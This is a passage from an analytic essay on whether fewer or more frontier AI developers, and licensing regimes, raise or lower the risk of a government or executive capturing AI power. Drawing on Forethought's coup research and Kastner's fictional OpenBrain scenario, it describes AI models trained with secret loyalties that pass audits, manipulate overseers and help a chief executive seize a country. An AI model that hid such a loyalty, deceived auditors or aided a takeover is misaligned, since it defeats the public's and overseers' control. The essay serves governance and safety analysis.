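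This supports the idea that a single holdout can undo the capture of a whole industry, but it is a weak test of the claim that more outlets cost more to capture. The number of channels hardly changed, so nobody can tell what Montesinos would have paid if there had been twice as many. The holdout also benefited from a bad economy and from Fujimori's recent victory in an election that most observers considered rigged. In Ukraine, President Leonid Kuchma stayed in office after similarly damaging recordings were released the same year. Independent Peruvian newspapers had accused the government of corruption for years without bringing it down.

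### From broadcasters to AI developers

The bargaining argument applies best to a government that wants control of every frontier developer and has to persuade them. If all but one had given in, the last independent company could sell to every customer who distrusted the others, so its independence would be worth more and the government would have to match that value. Licence costs that kept out new developers would reduce the total the government had to pay, as entry costs do in the model.

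More developers also means more people who could expose the plan. Montesinos dealt with more than 1,600 people, and his bookkeeper took the tape that ruined him. If each secret deal has an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 14% with three deals and 40% with ten. The chance that at least one developer is captured rises with their number in the same way, so ten developers look more dangerous than three if the worry is a single capture, but safer if the worry is a conspiracy that needs a deal with each of them.

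The analogy to media outlets fails for someone who can seize power without controlling every developer. The incumbent in Besley and Prat's model has to buy every outlet, because any outlet left out will publish, but someone who seizes one of ten AI developers gets a working frontier system whatever the other nine do.

A single independent AI developer may also provide less protection against a seizure of power than a single independent news channel. Channel N needed only a tape and a transmitter to expose wrongdoing, and once people had seen the tape, the exposure couldn't be undone. An independent AI developer could expose wrongdoing too, but that may not be enough if whoever is seizing power is using captured AI systems to run cyberattacks or direct weapons, and a small developer might not have the computing power to help anyone resist.

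Finally, the model assumes that outlets can refuse. A government that uses legal force, as in Ivcher's case, does not have to pay each company what its independence is worth. Ordering ten companies to comply may be little harder than ordering three, and the US government took over nearly all the country's railroads at once in 1917. Where the state prefers persuasion, large technology companies may be fairly easy to influence. Besley and Prat expect a media owner with other businesses to be easier to reward, because policy can help those businesses. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all have many businesses besides AI that a friendly government could help.

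### One Western project or several

Forethought compares the most concentrated case, a single Western AGI project, with several projects in terms of racing, power and security. Racing can raise the risk of capture because a developer in a hurry may not spend the time and money that safeguards against coups require, such as checks for secret loyalties.

A merger would end racing between Western companies, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. Regulation could also slow companies down without merging them. A merger would end useful kinds of competition too, such as companies examining each other's systems or publishing safety research to look responsible. Pooling Western computing power might lengthen the United States' lead over China, giving it more time to pause at a dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up, while bureaucracy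 slowed the American one.

The researchers consider ways to limit the power of a single project. For example, it could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and the law could bar it from political lobbying. They doubt these rules would last, because a policy is easier to reverse than competitive pressure.

Their findings on whether a single project would be easier to guard are mixed. It would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but it would attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. It might also have more staff than the companies it replaced, and so more people for a spy to recruit. In the discussion, one of the researchers compared three labs of 100 people each with a national project of 1,000. In another reply, the team expected the US government to be able to provide very strong security to between two and five projects.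 If that is right, security is a reason to have fewer than ten projects, but not to have only one.

The researchers say their tentative conclusion against merging could be wrong if several projects prove impossible to secure, if regulation can't restrain racing between them, or if someone designs a single project with reliable protection against coups. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10%. A reader who thinks it is much higher has more reason to favour a merger. The researchers expect how well either arrangement is run to matter more than which one is chosen.

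The main reply in the discussion is that each additional attempt to build AGI adds another chance of producing a misaligned system. One such system could be catastrophic even if all the others were safe, because attacking is easier than defending. On this view, the best policy is to make as few attempts as possible and inspect each one carefully. The argument is about accidents, but the risk that someone seizes at least one developer would likewise rise with the number of developers.

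*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a similar problem. If several well-meaning people can each take a risky step alone, and each relies on their own judgement, somebody will take it more often than is best. That problem comes from disagreement about whether the step is wise, but the argument about gambles holds even if everyone agrees on the odds, because the risks still add up.

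One of the Forethought researchers answered that a single responsible developer might save the rest by finding a way to align AI and sharing it, or by producing experimental evidence of danger that persuaded everyone else to slow down. The critic thought companies would be reluctant to give valuable methods to competitors. An uncaptured developer might similarly expose or resist a captured one, but the critic's doubt applies here too, since a company may have commercial reasons to stay quiet.

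Later in the same discussion, after becoming more worried about racing, the researcher wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six. The earlier example gives this some support. With *p* at 5% and *c* at 2%, going from one project to two cuts the chance of losing all of them from 6.9% to 2.2%, but raises the chance of losing at least one from 6.9% to about 12%. Going from two to six cuts the chance of losing all of them by only another 0.2 percentage points, and raises the chance of losing at least one to 28%. The argument for having six is that someone who captured one of them would control a much smaller share of the frontier.

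## Seizure by executives and other insiders

The chief executive of a frontier developer already runs the company, so they don't have to seize it. But to use its AI systems to take over a country, they would have to keep employees, customers and officials from stopping them. How hard that is depends largely on how many people's help they need.

### Why coups have needed many people

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to *AI-enabled coups*, an April 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought. The plotters rarely had the whole army behind them. Davidson explains how they managed without it in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AXRP podcast, where he draws on political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so each backs whichever side they expect the others to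 back. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that the generals have already joined them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, it tends to become true. Davidson thinks a tenth of the army can be enough if the rest don't know what their colleagues think.

In a large country, a tenth of the army is still tens of thousands of people, any of whom could refuse to take part or warn someone. The new rulers also need civil servants to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy running. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic government because discontent was so widespread.

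Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used the fighter planes it builds to stage a coup, and he gives two reasons: the weapons need soldiers, who are loyal to the law, and the state buys from several manufacturers, which would all have to collude. Fully autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers. If only one to three companies had the best AI and their systems designed all the weapons, collusion would be easier or unnecessary. A licensing regime that reduced the number of developers would therefore weaken the second protection.

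### AI staff that obey one leader

An executive who wanted to misuse a company's AI today would need engineers to do the work and security staff to overlook it. If AI systems held those jobs and obeyed the executive, the executive would have far fewer people to persuade. Suppose a plan requires ten employees to cooperate, and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is about 11%. If AI replaces eight of the ten, that chance rises to 64%.

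A company could end up with such a workforce without anyone planning a coup. *AI-enabled coups* describes a developer that builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical orders as well, but managers overrule them, arguing that this would make it less productive. If no law forbids planting a secret loyalty in the next model, the system will do so when asked.

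Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. This does not amount to an obedient workforce, because employees who no longer write the code can still decide what to build, notice an odd request and complain about it.

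The number of developers has little effect on how far any one company automates its staff, but it does affect what employees can do if they object. An engineer who resigns from one of ten frontier developers has nine others to work for, but if there is only one, the engineer has to keep quiet or leave the field.

### Secret loyalties

No government would knowingly buy an AI system loyal to a company's chief executive, so that loyalty would have to be kept secret outside the company. The executive would order the company's AI systems to build the same loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after.

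In April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought it would be very hard to plant a secret loyalty in an AI model unnoticed. Researchers could already train models to deceive their users, but the deception was crude and took a lot of technical work. AI that can do the research itself would reduce the number of human accomplices needed. It is uncertain whether detection will keep up. Even if detecting a loyalty is no harder than planting one, outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company, or less access to the model and its training data.

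An executive would also have to worry about being caught much later. Davidson points out on AXRP that someone could invent a better test five years on and run it on a stored copy of the model. Training records might also survive, and employees with their own analysis tools might start looking. He suspects that, for much of the period of rapid progress, the company's own AI would warn the executive that they might get caught.

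Other insiders could try the same thing. Davidson thinks the staff who do the final stages of training, which shape a model's personality and goals, are best placed to do so. They might need help from the people who test for hidden goals, or just access to the tests, to train the model to pass, so he favours keeping the two teams' work separate. A spy on the training team would have the same opportunity, but a chief executive can also overrule the people responsible for keeping the teams apart.

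A lone developer would have no rival with the expertise to expose a secret loyalty in its AI systems. Its own audits would also be unreliable, because the AI systems running them might share the loyalty. Several equally advanced developers would have the skills to check one another, but companies don't usually let competitors examine their training data, so much of the checking would fall to independent auditors. These auditors hire people with experience in frontier AI development, and a smaller industry trains fewer of them.

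### Exclusive access to the best models

An executive could also use AI that nobody else has. A model much better than any other at hacking or political strategy could help the executive outmanoeuvre opponents, even if no government ever bought it.

A lone developer would have little commercial reason to share such a model, but competing developers also delay releasing theirs. In 2025, companies were already using models internally for months before release. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that if AI speeds up AI research, a delay of a few months could create an enormous difference in capability.

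That difference was easy to see by late 2026:

- In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. The improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.
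- In September, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit the model's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported.
- In November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates, including one about keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

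Mills's sources are anonymous, and none of this evidence measures the gap. But some of it is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

This gives the company exclusive access, but not yet a handful of people within it, since many staff must be able to use models that the company relies on heavily for everyday work. The employees want to hold models back because they don't know how to control them, which is a good reason. A company that acts on that concern will still end up with AI that nobody outside can match.

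These models were kept internal while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were competing closely, so having several developers doesn't guarantee release. A licence that covers only release could widen the gap, since each refusal would leave a strong model available only to its developer. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good argument for licensing internal use too. Some researchers would instead require developers to sell whatever they use internally.

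### From the company to the state

In one path described in *AI-enabled coups*, a chief executive replaces most of the company's staff with obedient AI systems and has them make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. The company's AI pulls ahead of its rivals', so the government and the armed forces buy it or use it to design other systems. Their testers miss the hidden loyalty, partly because the company understands its models much better than they do. Later, perhaps during a political crisis, the executive orders the systems to seize power.

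Davidson thinks a coup could succeed even if only 10% of the military's AI systems obeyed the plotters, provided the other 90% did nothing when it was unclear who was in charge, much as wavering soldiers do in an ordinary coup. If one developer supplies everything, a single secret loyalty could reach every system the state uses. With three equal suppliers it would reach a third of them, and with ten it would reach a tenth, which by Davidson's estimate might still be enough. Buying from many suppliers would help much more if the uncompromised systems were designed to resist a coup instead of waiting for it to end.

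Davidson also sees technical obstacles. A company's general-purpose model probably won't pilot drones itself. It might help design hundreds of specialised systems, and the executive would need a hidden way to control enough of them. Contractors' staff, or simpler AI systems, would review the designs. The armed forces already worry about Chinese sabotage, and their precautions against it could also expose a plot by a supplier. Davidson thinks gaining this hidden control might be impossible.

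An executive might never need to use force. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours in a podcast interview that someone with secretly loyal AI systems throughout the government could have them ignore some orders and follow others, without seizing the radio stations. She also expects softer methods to matter, such as turning the public against opponents or making deals with other powerful organisations. Companies already use human lobbyists for this kind of thing. A huge AI workforce would let them do much more of it and make it harder to say when influence had become a coup.

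### Kastner's scenario

Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, published in October 2025, describes a takeover without any fighting. It borrows its timeline from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress and the best-known work of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published both.

In July 2027, the chief executive of OpenBrain, a fictional company, fears that the government will soon push him aside. AI does most of the company's research. He has a private version of the company's model that never refuses a request, and nobody monitors his conversations with it. He tells a few submissive employees that he is secretly investigating spies, and they give him the last permissions he needs. His AI systems then make the next model secretly loyal to him.

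The president creates a committee to oversee OpenBrain, and the chief executive loses his special access to the models. By then he doesn't need it, because the models already work for him and can manipulate the committee. In early 2028 the models help persuade the president to move all of the country's AI computing power into one project, which sidelines OpenBrain's American rivals. The rivals' leaders are suspicious and get permission to audit the model, but it is too capable for their tests. An ally of the chief executive wins the 2028 election and remains president in name, but the chief executive soon makes the important decisions.

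In this story, the number of developers falls because one of them has already been compromised. A company in OpenBrain's position could use a licensing regime to its advantage by lobbying for standards that only its own models met. Such lobbying would look far more ordinary than a president using emergency powers to shut companies down. This is a reason to be suspicious when the leading developer asks for strict rules, although an honest developer might ask for the same rules.

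Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over. They would go higher if small groups counted too. These are guesses, and the highest is ten times the lowest. The scenario also depends on four assumptions:

- Developers can give AI systems the goals they intend.
- Nobody can reliably check what goals a system has.
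- One company has a commanding lead, which is three to six months over its American rivals in the story.
- Its chief executive wants power and is willing to take it.

Kastner admits that the first two are in tension, because a developer who can't check a model's goals will struggle to know whether training has worked. This could deter a would-be dictator, because he couldn't tell a model that is secretly loyal to him from one that is only pretending to be until it was too late.

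Davidson finds this less reassuring. On AXRP, he argues that a company could check whether a model was really loyal by using tests it had held back from training. But he accepts that a coup would probably require rushing AI into the armed forces, and that an executive who feared misaligned AI would hesitate to do that.

Critics of the scenario have also questioned whether slightly biased news feeds and slightly worse advice for opponents could make someone a dictator. One compared OpenBrain's influence with TikTok's a few years ago, and doubted that TikTok could have put the Chinese government's chosen politician in power. He guessed that such methods could improve an executive's odds by a factor of ten at most. Kastner replied that the AI could tailor its approach to each person, and that the chief executive would already be famous and powerful. The critic then agreed that the plan would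 probably work if the AI was vastly better at politics than any human, but still doubted it would work if the AI was only as good as the best human politicians.

The AI Futures Project thinks a sufficiently concerned government could prevent such a takeover, and more easily than it could prevent AI systems from developing bad goals. The government would need to know what was happening inside the companies and have oversight that no employee could tamper with. Kastner also thinks a takeover becomes less likely if alignment is so difficult that the government has to coordinate a slowdown, because officials would then already be watching the companies closely.

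### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI's founders worried about this problem early on. In an email made public through Musk's lawsuit against the company, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that the goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". He objected to any structure in which one person could become a dictator if they chose to. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and when it set up a commercial subsidiary in 2019, the nonprofit's board kept control.

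The board used that control on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. It had clear legal authority to do so, and investors had no vote. But Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

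Critics of concentrated power can point out that OpenAI's board had every formal right to remove Altman as chief executive but could not keep him out for even a week. Altman, however, relied on the support of most of the staff and a partner with plenty of computing power, and without them he might well have stayed out. A workforce of AI systems would not resign in protest. That could help a board if the systems followed its instructions after a dismissal, but if they followed the chief executive's, the board would have no one to carry out its decision.

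The employees' threat to leave worked partly because they could go to Microsoft, which could give them computing power and access to much of OpenAI's technology. In a market with a single licensed developer, no other company could have offered this, and the staff would have had far less influence. In 2023 the threat protected the chief executive, but employees could also use it against one who was planning something illegal.

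OpenAI has changed its governance since then:

- Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after a law firm's review concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.
- In October 2025, the commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, which has to consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, though largely the same people sat on both boards.
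- The nonprofit also has a safety committee that can halt the release of a model. This power is less useful against an executive who wants to keep a model inside the company.
- In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, which was supposed to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, as Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported.

OpenAI's nonprofit still has the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, but the current board has not tested whether it could do so in practice. When an earlier board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, he was reinstated within days and most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats, which may deter current directors from trying. Meta's board would find it even harder to remove Mark Zuckerberg, because he controls a majority of shareholder votes and could replace the directors.

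Even so, boards may become the main check on executives. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies signed a commitment at the White House that leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive the results. A board that depends on the chief executive for its information, and can't remove him without losing the staff, would struggle to find out that he has tampered with a model.

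### Concentration inside a company

Licensing could change how many frontier developers there are without changing how many people control each one. Three developers that each have an independent board and employees who feel free to object could have stronger internal checks than ten that are each controlled by a single executive.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect control inside companies to become more concentrated for two reasons. As models become more dangerous, developers will restrict who can use them, but chief executives may be able to exempt themselves by claiming that monitoring slows them down or creates legal risks. Developers will also need fewer researchers once AI can do the research, and people who no longer need the best models may lose access to them.

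Obedient AI staff could affect the risk more than the number of companies does. In the earlier example, going from ten developers to three cut the chance of losing at least one from 40% to 14%. But if obedient AI staff raised the risk at each company from 5% to 30%, the chance for three developers would be 66%, well above the original 40% for ten.

Licence conditions could address this by, for example, requiring a developer to log how its executives use internal models, or to get several people's approval before anyone uses a version without safeguards. *AI-enabled coups* recommends such rules, along with audits for secret loyalties and security that works even against senior executives. It also suggests that regulation could require developers to seek approval before certain dangerous developments, which would be a form of licensing. Its recommendations therefore support both strict licence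 conditions on what happens inside a company and efforts to keep several companies in business.

The licences under discussion in 2026 mostly have purposes other than stopping insiders from seizing power. Under Amodei's proposal, for example, a model that was safe on all four counts but secretly loyal to the chief executive might pass, unless the testers counted hidden loyalty as a loss of control. Depending on its costs, such a regime could reduce the number of developers without limiting what executives can do inside those that remain.

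### Getting past the government

A chief executive who wants to take over a country has to get past its government, which can arrest people, cancel contracts, cut off electricity to data centres and call on the army. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter, estimates a 23% chance that a tiny group takes control of the future. It attributes about 8 of those 23 percentage points to routes that involve only a company leader, and the government's powers are the main reason that share is not higher.

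Davidson argues that a president who wants AI systems to obey presidential orders can demand it openly and claim to be acting within the law, whereas a chief executive who wants the same obedience has to hide this aim from everyone, possibly for years. But the executive starts with access to the best models, while a president would first have to take control of them.

Steckler (2026) writes in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that seizing hard power is much more difficult than many people in AI safety suggest. He is discussing AI systems that rebel against everyone. An executive would have some advantages over such systems, including money, lawyers and the right to give a company's staff orders, but would face the same armed forces.

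The best reply is *Could a company overpower nations*, a June 2026 essay in Planned Obsolescence by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. She argues that the state may come to depend on the company it needs to restrain. Software developers already need AI to find security flaws before attackers do, and police forces and armies may soon need it to defend against other people's AI. If one company's AI were far ahead, no other would be good enough, and the government would have to rely on that company even for protection against the company itself. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

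Both possibilities require a large lead. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within months of each other for the last couple of years, but she expects a lead of the same size to matter much more if AI starts to accelerate AI research. If progress stays gradual, the objection holds up well because the government can turn to another supplier. Having fewer developers would weaken the objection because the government would have fewer alternatives.

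The government also has to know that it has a problem. In April 2025, no law required developers to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. Later that year, California passed a law requiring large developers to send a state agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries would help if the assessments were honest, but an executive planning a coup would have a strong reason to distort them.

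Officials must also want to stop the company. A president who expected to gain from its plans might protect it from investigators, buy its systems for the armed forces and keep its rivals from getting licences.

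## How a government takes control of AI developers

A president who wants to control frontier AI has to get it from the companies that already have it. American law offers many ways to put pressure on those companies but few ways to take them over. These are the main ones, roughly from the mildest to the strongest:

| Power | What it lets the government do | Who has to agree | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
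| Licence conditions | Set terms a developer must meet to train, keep or release a model | Congress, if the licence is compulsory | Courts can strike down arbitrary conditions |
| Procurement terms | Decide which models agencies buy, and on what terms | The agency, using money from Congress | A company can decline to sell |
| Export controls | Stop chips, software or model weights from going abroad | The president or the Commerce Department | Less reach over purely domestic use |
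| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Freeze assets and block transactions that involve a foreign interest | The president, who must declare an emergency | The threat must come from abroad, and a freeze does not transfer ownership |
| Defense Production Act (DPA) | Put government orders first, allocate supplies, demand information | The president | Needs a link to national defence, and most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it |
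| Equity stake | Vote shares or veto certain decisions | The company, and usually Congress for the money | Only the rights in the deal |
| Expropriation | Take ownership of the company | Congress | The Constitution requires compensation |

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal memo from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that a robust licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation, though a president could put parts of one in place with existing powers. A licensing law would therefore give presidents a power they don't have now, no matter how many developers received licenses.

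### Licence conditions and contracts

If officials write separate conditions for each developer, they need staff who understand that company's models and have time to negotiate. Fifteen developers would take roughly five times as much work as three. Having more developers therefore gives them some protection against a president who wants special favours from each one, because the White House can handle only a limited number of negotiations. It doesn't protect them against a single rule that applies to everyone, or against a president who punishes one company to pressure the rest.

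A developer can challenge an unlawful condition in court. But the case might take years, and a frontier model is out of date within months, so the developer may accept the condition.

Contracts can also give the government a lot of control over companies it doesn't own. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) gives the example of defence firms such as Lockheed Martin, whose main customer is the US government. The government decides which of their staff get security clearances, limits what they can share with foreigners and places its own employees in their plants to monitor production. AI companies have many more private customers, so they can better afford to lose the government's business.

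Having more developers can make one company's refusal less effective. Suppose a president wants AI to search private messages to identify political opponents, and each developer independently has a 30% chance of agreeing to supply it. The chance that at least one agrees is 66% with three developers and 97% with ten. One supplier would be enough if its model could do the job.

### Why developers probably can't leave

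The president does not need Congress's approval to change which items require an export licence. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a president who declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad can freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. Congress can pass a resolution to end the emergency, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

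Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that these two powers would be enough to stop a frontier developer from moving abroad. To escape the government's reach, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property:

- Moving controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company still owns them. Smugglers move chips in batches of a few thousand, whereas a frontier developer would need to move millions.
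- If the company left its chips behind, it would struggle to replace them, because the government could threaten to cut off chipmakers from American equipment and software.
- Almost any move would involve transactions with foreigners, which the president could block under IEEPA. Any bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would have to refuse to help.
- Taking the model weights abroad would be illegal. If a very capable model appeared overseas without a long training run, officials would guess where it came from.

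The Supreme Court has ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) doesn't authorise tariffs, but Redwood Research, an AI safety group, considers outright restrictions a different matter because tariffs are taxes. Companies have resisted regulation by threatening to leave, and Redwood expects that threat to stop working.

Employees could still leave with their own money. Redwood doubts that they could compete with the developers that stayed using only what they remembered. This is the most debatable part of the argument, since people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic and caught up within a few years. But Anthropic had American investors and data centres, which a company in exile would lack.

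The number of developers makes little difference here, because one change to the export rules can bind thirty American companies as easily as three. Developers already in other countries are a better safeguard, though the US government can also put pressure on their chip suppliers.

### The Defense Production Act

Lawfare considered three laws that might allow a president to make developers submit their models for vetting. It quickly dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Communications Act of 1934, which left the Defense Production Act (DPA).

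Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, early in the Korean War. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* describes it as a collection of authorities, some narrow and others potentially broad, although some people think of it as a power to nationalize industry. The best-known authority lets the government put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers. The company generally has to accept these orders, and wilful refusal is a crime, but it may reject an order for something it doesn't supply or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale.

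In February 2026, the Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic change its terms of service. jhallard says in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that it is still unclear how the act could have applied. It is also unclear whether a developer that sells a model with safeguards "supplies" the same model without them.

Another part of the act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, which might include computing power in a crisis. The government can also use the DPA to demand information. In 2023, President Biden invoked it to make companies building especially large AI models report on their training, cybersecurity and safety tests, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023). That one order covered every developer whose models were above the size threshold. President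 Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The president's authority under the act depends on the meaning of "national defense". The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, quotes the legal definition, which includes energy production, homeland security, space and "any directly related activity". A president could probably fit frontier AI into that definition easily.

### Buying or taking a company

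A government needs a company's agreement to take an equity stake in it, although the company may agree because it fears the consequences of refusing. In August 2025, the US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel but agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received a single "golden share". That share lets the president veto decisions such as moving the company's headquarters, so it gives the government more control than its much larger stake in Intel does.

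Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accuses Trump's supporters of hypocrisy for welcoming such stakes after years of calling Democrats socialists. The charge may be fair, and it suggests that a future president of either party could find support for owning part of an AI company.

Expropriation is much harder. As Redwood notes, a president can't seize private property without the consent of Congress, and the sections of the DPA that once allowed it have expired. Some narrower laws survive, including a 1948 conscription law that lets the president take over a plant if it refuses certain military orders. Congress wrote that law with factories in mind, and using it against an AI developer would almost certainly lead to a lawsuit.

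Even if Congress voted for a takeover, the government would have to pay the companies' owners. The price would depend on the companies' total value, so seizing ten companies worth $100 billion each would cost the same as seizing two worth $500 billion each. The government also couldn't force researchers to stay, but if it seized every American developer, researchers who quit would have no other developer in the country to work for.

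### The railroads and the steel mills

The US government has taken over most of a major industry at once several times, including the telephone and telegraph systems in 1918 and the coal mines in 1943. Its seizures of the railroads in 1917 and the steel mills in 1952 both involved many companies, but the courts ruled differently on them.

In December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War, freight was piling up on the way to the eastern ports. President Woodrow Wilson took control of nearly all the country's railroads, which belonged to hundreds of companies. Congress had authorised wartime seizures of transport systems in 1916. In March 1918, it guaranteed each railroad an annual payment equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917, so the owners had little reason to resist. The Supreme Court upheld federal control in 1919. The railroad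 unions wanted public ownership to continue, but Congress returned the railroads to their owners in March 1920.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills, and told the companies' presidents to keep running them on the government's behalf. No law authorised this, and Congress had rejected a similar power five years earlier. The companies sued immediately. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. He returned the mills the same day, and the workers then struck for more than seven weeks.

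The courts allowed the government's takeover of the railroads but reversed its takeover of the steel mills, even though the railroads had many more owners. The decisive difference was that Congress had approved only the railroad takeover. The number of companies did not make either order much harder to issue. Likewise, if a government can take over every AI developer with one order, adding more developers does little to prevent a takeover.

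The steel case also shows that one company with the money and courage to sue can defeat an order for every company it covers. If each developer independently has a 50% chance of suing, the chance that at least one does is 88% with three developers and 99.9% with ten. Having more developers helps, but three that don't depend on the president's goodwill might be safer than ten that do. The steel companies' win also depended on Truman obeying the ruling.

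### Qwest and the call records

After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) asked large telephone companies, without a court order, for records of their customers' calls. USA Today revealed this in 2006 and reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had cooperated. Verizon and BellSouth disputed its account, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that those two had contracts with the NSA to supply the records. Qwest, which served 14 mostly western states, refused after its chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, asked whether the agency had a warrant or other legal authority and concluded that it didn't.

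Nacchio's refusal protected Qwest's customers for a time, but it didn't stop the programme. Records from the other companies were still useful, and Qwest couldn't easily warn the public because the programme was secret. From 2006 a secret court ordered companies to hand over records in bulk, which made it harder to refuse. In 2008 Congress barred lawsuits against companies that had helped with the surveillance. In 2007 a jury convicted Nacchio of insider trading. He claimed that the government had withheld contracts from Qwest to punish it for refusing, but he never proved it.

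Channel N helped bring down Peru's government because it could show people the evidence, whereas Qwest only withheld its own data. An AI developer that refused a secret government request might well end up in Qwest's position, especially if the government had another supplier.

Even that refusal might have been less likely with fewer companies. From 1945 to 1975, the NSA and its predecessors obtained copies of international telegrams from the three main American companies that carried them, and none of the three ended the arrangement. But telegraph companies in 1945 had just been through a world war, and the two cases differ in too many other ways to show that the number of companies explains the different outcomes.

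In the telephone case, the government gained access that went beyond accountable limits without any company changing owners. Truman's seizure of the steel mills was illegal, but he announced it openly, wanted to keep steel production going, and returned the mills when he lost in court. The danger of government capture depends more on whether courts, legislators and the public can see and stop what officials are doing than on who owns the company.

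### Soft nationalization

A government may never need to own an AI developer if it can get what it wants through orders and contracts. In 2024, researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued that the United States would probably take control of frontier AI this way. In the process they call "soft nationalization," officials would use one power after another as their national security worries grew, and would fully nationalize developers only as a last resort.

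Their list of possible measures includes limits on training runs, customers and uses, vetting of key staff, control over which research a company can publish, and government shareholdings. The choice would depend on events. In one scenario, China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of top American researchers in early 2027 by offering salaries in the tens of millions of dollars, and the US government responds with relatively light controls. In another, set in late 2029, it imposes heavier controls after receiving intelligence about a Chinese breakthrough.

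There are several reasons to doubt that the US government would simply take over AI companies. American politicians generally favour private competition. Companies such as Google and Microsoft are each worth more than a trillion dollars, which makes them very hard to buy. Their AI work is also so closely tied to the rest of their business that the government would find it hard to take only that part.

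A critic objected that these reasons treat AI as a normal technology. The critic argued that Washington would find a way around the legal and financial problems if it became convinced that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would decide the balance of power. The reply was that the government could control AI without owning it, by directing how companies used it for weapons and cybersecurity while leaving most commercial uses alone.

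A president with bad intentions would prefer to control AI developers without owning them, because this soft nationalization needs no vote in Congress, costs much less and attracts less attention. It takes more of officials' time than a single seizure, because it builds up through many separate decisions. Reducing the field to three developers would cut that work, so it would probably help soft nationalization more than it would help outright expropriation.

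### The case for public ownership

Some people think the public should own frontier AI because they fear concentrated power. The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman made this argument in two pieces in the autumn of 2026.

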